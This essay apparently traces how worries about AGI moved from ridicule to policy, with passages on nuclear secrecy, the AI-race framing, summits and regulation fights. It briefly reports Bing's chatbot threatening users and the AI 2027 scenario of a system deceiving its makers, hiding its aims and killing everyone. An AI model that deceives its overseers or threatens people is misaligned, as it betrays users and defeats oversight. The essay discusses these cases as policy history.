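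After German scientists split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it safer "to assume that it would happen" and take precautions.

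By March 1939, Columbia University's group in New York and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris had each found that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons. The Columbia group asked its journal to delay printing, but Joliot's group published. Szilard argued that the most important fact, the number of neutrons per split atom, was still secret. On 31 March he and a friend proposed by telegram that authors still send papers to journals to get credit for their discoveries, but that the journals hold the papers back. Laboratories in four countries would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

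Joliot refused. He believed in open science, feared that others would publish first, and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. But in his cable he gave press coverage as the reason. An American news service had reported on 24 February that scientists in Washington had seen neutrons coming from uranium, and Joliot concluded that it was too late for secrecy. Szilard replied that the Washington result was harmless because it concerned a different and much weaker emission. In Weart's account, an excited science journalist helped to wreck the agreement. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a single published letter.

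On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. The article led physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, which began official research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that a publication can start a race between states. But those who reacted were specialists who understood what the number implied, and public fear had little to do with it.

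Secrecy worked better the following year. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi was angry but eventually agreed. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it and spent the war short of the rare alternative, heavy hydrogen. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Louis Turner at Princeton also held back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. By the summer of 1940, American physicists had set up their own committee, without government involvement, to review fission papers before publication.

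The silence also made a Soviet physicist suspicious. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, who was serving in the Red Army, looked through foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular biography, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. People who distrust secrecy like to cite this story, but Flyorov's letter was only one influence on Stalin, whose spies would have told him about the bomb even if the journals had kept publishing nuclear articles. According to the archive's summary of a letter by Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director, Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 after pressure from his own scientists and intelligence reports about the American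 and British project.

The physicists hid specific measurements, and withholding one of them probably delayed Germany by years. Under the low-profile argument, people would hide something vaguer, the belief that AGI is important and possible. The AI equivalent of what the physicists did would be withholding a new training method, which a laboratory can do regardless of what the public thinks of robots. A subject that has never been popular does leave no sudden silence for someone like Flyorov to notice, but by 2017 it was too late to keep AGI obscure, because AI researchers published nearly everything they did and *Superintelligence* was a bestseller.

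### AlphaGo, China and Putin

The two years around the LessWrong post offer a better test of whether AGI's reputation was holding states back. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Many experts had thought this was about a decade away, because Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. Two days after the last game, South Korea's government announced that it would spend one trillion won, then about $860 million, on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late. The match probably sped up existing plans, since officials can hardly have designed such a programme in two days.

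The Chinese government moved more slowly and on a larger scale. In July 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, calling AI a new focus of international competition. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee's defeat had been a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, found that the match had also prompted high-level military seminars. AlphaGo was not the only influence, because China had already named AI as a priority for its internet industry in 2015, and the government had seen the White House publish AI reports in 2016.

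On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". The LessWrong contributor had worried about almost exactly this belief three months earlier. Yet Putin also said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, and his government did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019. On Twitter, Musk responded to Putin's remarks by saying that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He meant this as a warning, but he was also telling his millions of followers that such a competition was under way.

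The order of events suggests that demonstrations of what AI could do moved governments more than talk of AGI did. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had been warning about superintelligence since 2014, and no government had responded with a large programme to build it. South Korea's announcement came two days after an AlphaGo match. China's plan dealt mainly with industry, public services and defence, and officials could want better factories or surveillance without believing in AGI. But AlphaGo came from a laboratory whose stated goal was to build AGI, so its success also made AGI seem more plausible. A handful of events over two years is not enough to separate the effect of demonstrated capability from the effect of the idea of AGI.

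If capability mattered more, a low profile would have delayed an arms race very little. DeepMind staged the match in front of the world's press because it and Google wanted the attention, and people worried about safety could not have stopped them. Their silence would have removed the warnings from public debate but not the demonstrations, so governments would have learned what AI could do without hearing why it might be dangerous.

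These plans also fall short of an arms race. Spending more on AI research can lead to neglecting safety, but the two are not the same.

### Talk of a race as a danger in itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined this change while it was happening. They wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in November 2017, two months after Putin's remark, and it jointly won a best paper award at a new conference on AI and ethics. They accepted that talk of a race partly described real events, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. But they assessed the talk separately from the race, because it could do harm even where it was exaggerated. Both the talk and the race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict between countries more likely.

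The belief that a race is under way can help create one, even if neither side was racing at first. If American officials hear that China is racing, they have a reason to spend more and regulate less, and Chinese officials can then cite the American decision as a reason to do the same.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked how people could describe the development of powerful AI in ways that would encourage cooperation, and did not propose keeping AI out of public discussion. Their advice is easier to follow than the low-profile argument, because a researcher who talks to a journalist can still decline to call the subject a race. It is harder to show that the choice of words matters much. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a 2026 essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School, challenges the same language. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*,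 the contributors think this language is powerful because it can become self-fulfilling. That is a reasonable theory, but governments also compete over technologies when nobody uses the word "race".

Companies that sell AI have a stronger motive than people who fear AGI to make it look like a prize, and much more money. The 2017 post had assumed that the people who feared AGI were the most likely to make it look that way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh later worked on with journalists, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in advertisements and congressional hearings.

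### How much delay would make up for lost research

The author's doubt about losing talent and funding can be put as a calculation. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that with publicity AGI will arrive in *T* months, and that a low profile would add *D* months but would reduce the safety research done each month by a fraction *f*. The total amount of research is the same either way when

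(1 − *f*) × (*T* + *D*) = *T*, which means *f* = *D* / (*T* + *D*).

If AGI is ten years away and a low profile adds one year, *f* is 12/132, or about 9 percent. Keeping quiet is worthwhile only if the field loses less than that share of its research. A delay of two years would justify losing up to 17 percent of the research, and a delay of five years would justify losing up to a third.

The real loss might well have been larger. In January 2015, after the publicity of the previous year, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research, and that summer the institute announced grants to 37 projects. This was probably more than the whole field had spent in 2014. If publicity doubled the amount of research, a low profile would have halved it, and AGI would have had to arrive ten years later to make up the difference.

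This version understates the case for a low profile because it treats every month of research as equally useful. Researchers can probably learn more from systems that are close to AGI than from the much simpler ones of 2017. If each month of delay were worth three ordinary months, a two-year delay would make up for losing 37.5 percent of the research, and making up for losing half would take a delay of 40 months instead of 120.

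The calculation also leaves out any corner-cutting that an earlier race would cause, which counts in favour of silence, and any safety rules that public pressure would produce, which counts against it. The research money also didn't depend on reaching the general public. Musk had read Bostrom's book, and he might have given the same $10 million even if newspapers had never printed pictures of the Terminator. The main difficulty is estimating *D*. People in 2017 could count grants and researchers, but they had no way to tell how long the world's governments would have ignored AGI if its critics had kept quiet.

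## Warnings reach governments, 2018 to mid-2024

By 2018 OpenAI and DeepMind were openly trying to build AGI, and governments barely reacted, although the publicity of 2014 had made the subject hard to miss. This baffled people who worried about AGI, because they thought whoever built it might gain power comparable to that of a private nuclear arsenal or software that could break into any computer. If a company had announced that it was building either of those, officials would have intervened at once.

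The usual explanation was that officials saw talk of AGI as marketing by overconfident companies. Some people blamed incompetence instead, noting that even after Covid-19, governments were doing little to prepare for another pandemic, a danger that was widely taken seriously. Others thought AGI would arrive gradually, so no company would gain a decisive lead.

A comparison with other ambitious companies explains more. SpaceX planned to settle Mars, fusion start-ups promised almost unlimited energy, and cryptocurrency enthusiasts hoped to replace national currencies. Governments bought rocket launches from SpaceX and worried about tax evasion through cryptocurrency, but they mostly ignored the grander plans. They treated AI companies the same way, dealing with their products and disregarding their stated goal of building AGI. If this is right, governments would start to react once a product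 made AGI look plausible, even if people still ridiculed the idea.

One exception was the British government, which wrote in its national AI strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI. It attached no large programme to this statement, and few people outside the field noticed it.

### The dispute over *The Terminator*

In 2022, people who wanted AI risk to get more attention were still arguing about whether to mention its most famous fictional version, though most of the prominent ones avoided it. The podcaster Sam Harris had told Yudkowsky in 2018 that they should get the "cartoon fear" of malicious robot armies out of the way before discussing anything else, and Piper thought films about such armies had made the subject look ridiculous.

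skluug, who wanted campaigners to accept the comparison, conceded that it has weaknesses. The time travel is absurd. The war is also a roughly fair fight, and Skynet never does anything as clever as a superintelligence might. But that makes the real danger worse than the film, which is an odd reason for telling people not to think of it.

A Vox article had argued that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*, drawing on two scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which the article described as persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant control over resources in general, including the military, so his scenario was closer to the film than the article suggested. skluug objected mainly on grounds of honesty, arguing that campaigners should ask whether the comparison is accurate before asking whether it will embarrass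 anyone.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper, took skluug's side in the Slow Boring article *The case for Terminator analogies*. He wrote that most people will never read *Superintelligence* and admitted he had skimmed it. He meant the comparison to apply only to Skynet, and blamed the confusion on the android, which gets most of the screen time. He suggested that a safety researcher who is asked at a party whether the job is "like the Terminator" should answer "Basically!" and then explain which part.

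Yglesias also thought that if the films annoyed researchers who dismissed the risk, they must be useful to those who did not. He cited a BBC article that compared the effect of *The Terminator* on opinions about AI to that of *Jaws* on opinions about sharks. The researchers' annoyance is weak evidence that the films were useful, because marine biologists had good reason to be annoyed by *Jaws*.

A viewer who takes the whole Terminator story seriously could learn both that AGI is dangerous and that her own side had better build it first, a lesson that supporters of the comparison may not want. In the third film, the heroes discover that destroying one laboratory only delayed Skynet, which Yglesias attributes to rival militaries that would never stop competing. He concluded that an American ban on AGI would be "unilateral disarmament" and that people needed to build a safe system that could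 head off the dangerous ones. OpenAI's founders had reasoned in much the same way.

Piper and Yglesias were partly thinking of different audiences. A film everyone knows is a good way to reach someone who has never heard of alignment, but it works poorly with an official who fears looking foolish. Yglesias wasn't sure the general public needed to understand the subject at all.

### Bing's chatbot and the pause letter

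On 7 February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft added a chatbot based on a newer OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Within days users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

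*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written for people working on AGI safety, describes two sceptics who changed their minds around this time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, still doubted that language models were intelligent, but he became more worried about the danger because OpenAI and Microsoft had rushed out their products and pushed Google to do the same. Russ Roberts, an economist whose podcast has an older and more conservative audience, seemed largely persuaded after interviewing a guest about extinction. Two examples are weak evidence, as the essay more or less admits, and Marcus was reacting to the companies' haste as much as to the chatbot's behaviour.

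In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no leading laboratory paused. Some readers suspected that people who were losing the race wanted to slow down the leaders, and Musk had given them grounds by registering a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

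Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *TIME*, he called the proposed pause "better than no moratorium" but thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like the conditions of the time, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the ban.

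### Laughter at the White House

Peter Doocy of Fox News raised Yudkowsky's claim at the White House press briefing on 30 March, according to the official transcript kept by The American Presidency Project. He first asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI, as the people who signed the pause letter wanted. She referred him to the administration's October 2022 blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" and to a "comprehensive process" for dealing with the risks. Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". She and others laughed.

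"It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process again. Doocy then asked whether President Joe Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, which is the turning point in Skynet's story and not what Yudkowsky argued. She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and eventually thanked Doocy "for the drama".

The laughter is not quite as damning as campaigners have made it sound. Doocy was playing for a laugh, the question just before his was about whether Biden would throw the first pitch at a baseball game, and most of the people laughing were reporters. Still, Jean-Pierre had no answer to Doocy's question, and she could get away without one because the room treated it as a joke. The news site Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* covered the exchange as comedy, with "robot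 apocalypse" in the headline. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* was more sober and described the White House as "largely on the sidelines".

In RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023), a technology writer who disagreed with Yudkowsky also "saw nothing to chuckle at", fearing that dire warnings might halt a technology that could improve people's lives. Yudkowsky was getting a better hearing than he had expected. He told TIME that he had thought he would be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and soon he was a guest on the podcast of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman.

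### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Critics could dismiss Hawking as a physicist and Musk as a showman, but Hinton was an expert on neural networks. Three days later President Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies and told them that their work had enormous potential and enormous danger.

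On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. They included Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Another signatory was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun.

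The organisers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed on other questions could sign it. On the page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they explain that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. This directly addressed the problem that ridicule had kept privately worried researchers silent. The statement compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already had departments for, and did not mention films.

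Reporters asked Jean-Pierre about extinction from AI again, and this time nobody laughed. According to *AI will kill us all* (2023), a newsletter item, she would not say whether Biden shared the belief and said only that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time.

The British government had acted slightly earlier. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety.

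### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. It also covered privacy, civil rights, workers and the labelling of AI-generated content. Most of the order concerned ordinary harms, but its definition of the models needing the closest oversight included any that could evade human control through deception.

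In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) described for the Associated Press how Biden had come to care about AI. His science advisers discussed it at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled being told that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace". The deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a person's voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien reported that the prospect of fake images and sounds led Biden to prioritise labelling, and that he wanted to stop fraudsters from phoning older people in a relative's voice.

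According to the end of the account, Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, where Reagan had watched *WarGames* forty years earlier. The villain in *Dead Reckoning* is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched the film with Biden, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

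Other outlets turned this remark into the reason for the order. Fortune (2023), which had also published the Associated Press report, wrote two days later that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign". Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, collected similar headlines, including one from the AV Club claiming that Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after the film. None of the articles added any information about the order to the original report. Drezner judged the film's role "modest at best" and suspected it had impressed Reed more than Biden.

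The dates support him. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, two months after Biden had warned the companies about the danger of their work. By 21 July, when seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House, officials had announced that they were preparing an executive order. After *WarGames*, Reagan asked a general a question and his officials produced an answer, but nobody has reported Biden asking for anything because of the Entity. The film may have added to his unease, but Reed's account connects the specific policies to fakes that Biden had seen and heard.

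### The Bletchley summit

Two days after the order, on 1 November, officials from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. The governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also mentioned the problems of controlling such models and aligning them with human intent. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models, and the participants commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio as chair.

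Governments still disagreed about which dangers to stress. Vice-President Kamala Harris made a version of the distraction objection in a speech in London that day, arguing that an older person who loses health insurance because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

Governments discussed loss of control over AI at a summit less than seven years after the European Parliament cut a reference to human survival from its resolution on robots. Nobody called the summit's declaration far-fetched, though it was not binding.

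### What ended the ridicule

Fiction is the least likely cause of the change in officials' tone. *The Terminator* had been famous throughout the years of ridicule, and the only new film officials mentioned came out after the change.

AI's new abilities mattered a great deal. Biden's staff described him reacting to things he had seen and heard, and millions of people had used ChatGPT. These abilities also changed expert opinion. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, thought such abilities were decades away. Doubt about timing had been the best reason for official inaction in 2016, and much of that doubt disappeared within a few months.

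ChatGPT had already been available for four months, and GPT-4 for two weeks, when reporters laughed at Doocy's question. The main change between that briefing and the end of May was in who was giving the warning. AI did not become much more capable in that time. Two leaders later showed that the signatories' standing mattered. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech before the summit in October as the view of hundreds of leading experts, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet.

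Warnings from famous people had not been enough in 2014, when Hawking and Musk got headlines and then a Luddite Award. Most likely, working systems persuaded prominent researchers in 2023, and those researchers then made it safe for officials to discuss extinction. But two press briefings are weak evidence for separating the causes, and a less theatrical reporter than Doocy might have got a serious reply in March.

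In July 2024, Bengio judged that extreme risks "are not being systematically ridiculed anymore" but that people were "still not taking them seriously enough". He wanted governments to do more, so he had little reason to exaggerate how far attitudes had improved. He doubted that decision-makers who knew about the risk had imagined it vividly or would take unusual steps to reduce it. Laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, and he thought nobody could honestly rule out AGI arriving sooner.

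The record up to then supports his view. Signatories had compared AI to nuclear war, yet the American and British governments had responded mainly with testing, reporting and voluntary promises. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model, but each company would set that level itself. The European Union had gone further by adopting a binding AI law, which requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks.

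### The charge of company hype

The signatures made the warning respectable, but some came from executives whose companies sold AI, which gave critics a new reason to distrust it. In October 2023 Andrew Ng accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with free, openly available models. LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. This was easy to believe because Altman had told a Senate committee in May that the government should license the developers of the most capable models.

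This criticism combines two accusations. One is that talk of extinction advertises the product by making it sound powerful. The other is that it helps the leading companies get rules that keep competitors out.

The charge that the warnings were advertising fits some of the evidence. The three chief executives who signed the statement went on building the systems they had warned about, and their companies raised billions of dollars. But Altman and Musk had written about the danger in private emails in 2015, before they had a product. Hinton gave up a job at Google to talk about it, and Bengio worked at a university. If fear of extinction reliably sold AI, Meta's leaders would also have had reason to sign, but they did not. Bengio makes a similar charge against the other side, writing that arguments for going faster often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies that profit from haste.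 Each side can accuse the other of a financial motive, which is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits.

The worry about control is harder to answer, because both it and the extinction warnings could be right. *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that critics think taking the idea of extinction seriously leads at best to wasted time and money, and at worst to "disastrous policy ideas". A badly run licensing system would be one. A large company can afford lawyers and safety paperwork that a start-up or a university cannot, and once it has a licence, it has good reason to want the rules kept strict for others.

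The companies did not seem to want every possible rule, however. In 2022 OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI law. Critics can reply that it wanted only rules it could help to write. The rule that the United States adopted in 2023 did little to shut out newcomers. The executive order's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. No model was then known to have used that many, and only a company with a very large budget could have done so. A licence that every developer needed would have been much more likely to protect OpenAI and Google from competition.

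## AGI as a national contest, mid-2024 to 2025

In 2023 American and British officials began to discuss advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Over the next two years many people in Washington also came to see it as a contest the United States had to win. According to the low-profile argument of 2017, this belief would set off an arms race.

### The case for winning

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, an alignment researcher, for leaking information, a charge he disputed. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. If computing power and methods kept improving at the same rate, he expected another jump of that size by 2027, which made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He thought AI systems could then take over AI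 research and perhaps make a decade of progress in a year. The country in front would have superintelligence while its rivals were still working on AGI, so "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

He concluded that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China. He wanted American laboratories to guard their discoveries against Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

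Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, treat Aschenbrenner as a clear example of the "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else and be able to keep the system under control. Aschenbrenner was less confident about control than this doctrine implies. He wrote that unless someone solved alignment, there was no particular reason to expect superintelligent systems to keep obeying people. But he took this as another reason to be ahead, because a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Under his plan, once China could see that it would lose, the United States would offer it a deal, promising to leave its government alone and share the benefits in return for limits on superintelligence.

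*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that for this to work, China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and the American government would have to want to spend its lead on safety. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use Aschenbrenner's own premises to argue against him. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, the state that is losing has a strong reason to go to war before the race ends.

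Aschenbrenner soon had money at stake as well. Transformer reports that shortly after publishing the essays he started a hedge fund, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion.

Some of President Biden's officials were already thinking along similar lines before the essays appeared. They restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and after ChatGPT's release several of them came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give a lasting advantage to whoever had it. In January 2025 Axios reported that all its background conversations with Biden's top officials had returned to keeping China from "beating us to the AI punch". That March the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein interviewed one of them, Ben Buchanan, for a podcast titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". *The AGI Mythology*, a critique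 from the AI Now Institute, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" and cites the interview.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked for long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for priority over other buyers when supplies ran short. Neither request concerned safety. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI itself.

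### DeepSeek, Paris and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and said the final training run of its base model had cost less than $6 million. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

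People mostly took DeepSeek's R1 as proof of what they already thought. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day the model was released. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Dario Amodei of Anthropic concluded instead that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports. But he shared Sacks's goal, writing that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

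Three weeks later, Vice-President JD Vance spoke at a summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. Vance didn't dismiss safety altogether. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company, a suspicion that many critics of the companies share. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

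Democrats in Congress used much the same language about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing system two years earlier, now recommended "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

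In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that this treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Most of the plan concerned removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American technology abroad. It treated risk more seriously than the speech in Paris had. It acknowledged that developers poorly understand the inner workings of their best models, and it recommended research on controlling them and government tests for dangerous abilities.

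This was a different race from Aschenbrenner's. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration later let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, and it would hardly have helped its rival this way if it expected superintelligence to decide the fate of nations.

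### "Doomer" and "science fiction"

Ridicule continued after officials began to take AI seriously. Opponents of regulation now mocked people who thought AI was dangerous as "doomers", but did not mock the belief in AI's power.

The biggest fight of 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model had. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths. Andrew Ng told the *Financial Times* that the bill created "massive liabilities for science-fiction risks". Yann LeCun blamed it on "delusional think-tanks". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill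 would "let China take the lead on AI".

The opponents also made arguments that did not rely on ridicule. Ng thought that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, since an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb and nobody holds its manufacturer responsible for both. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, feared that the bill would harm open models. A developer can't switch off a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, so a company liable for their changes might stop releasing models, which university researchers depend on. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, raised the distraction objection, that the bill dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing ones such as discrimination and fake sexual images. Supporters could answer some of these objections, because the cost threshold exempted nearly every start-up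 and university, and Wiener narrowed the liability before the final vote.

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill comfortably, so the label "science fiction" did not deter many legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, though he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people false confidence, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

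In August 2025, after many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 less impressive than they had expected, Sacks announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading companies' models were converging in ability, whereas the doomers had predicted that one would improve itself and leave the others behind. Convergence is evidence against a sudden takeover by a single company, but it is little evidence of whether any of these models would be safe if they became much more capable. Sacks was also judging a forecast about the rest of the decade by a few months of product releases. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* described the use of AI agents in building new AI as arguably an early stage of the process Sacks had ruled out.

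Warnings about China did not always persuade lawmakers. In 2025 technology companies backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Lawfare quotes advertisements for a moratorium that warned "we can't let China get the upper hand". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Many Republicans wanted their states to be able to protect children and musicians from AI, and they did not think competition with China was a good enough reason to give that up.

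### Warnings with readers in both parties

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In the scenario, an American company builds AI systems that take over its research, and Chinese spies steal one of them. The company then finds evidence that a newer system is misleading its makers. The company's leaders have to decide whether to stop using the system, knowing that China is only months behind.

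*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the company keeps going and the AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds a safer system, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario "speculative science fiction", which is a fair description of its form, but *AI 2027* is closer to the technical argument about AI risk than the famous films are. Its AI system has no grievance against people, hides its aims until it can win, and gets its chance because two governments are afraid of each other.

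*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, warned against racing to build advanced AI. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it and that he worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government would pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether a pause would leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He seems to have accepted both the danger and the case for not stopping.

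A House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI that June. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an advanced system and have to deal with it as an independent power. Officials in 2016 would probably have considered that question a subject for fiction.

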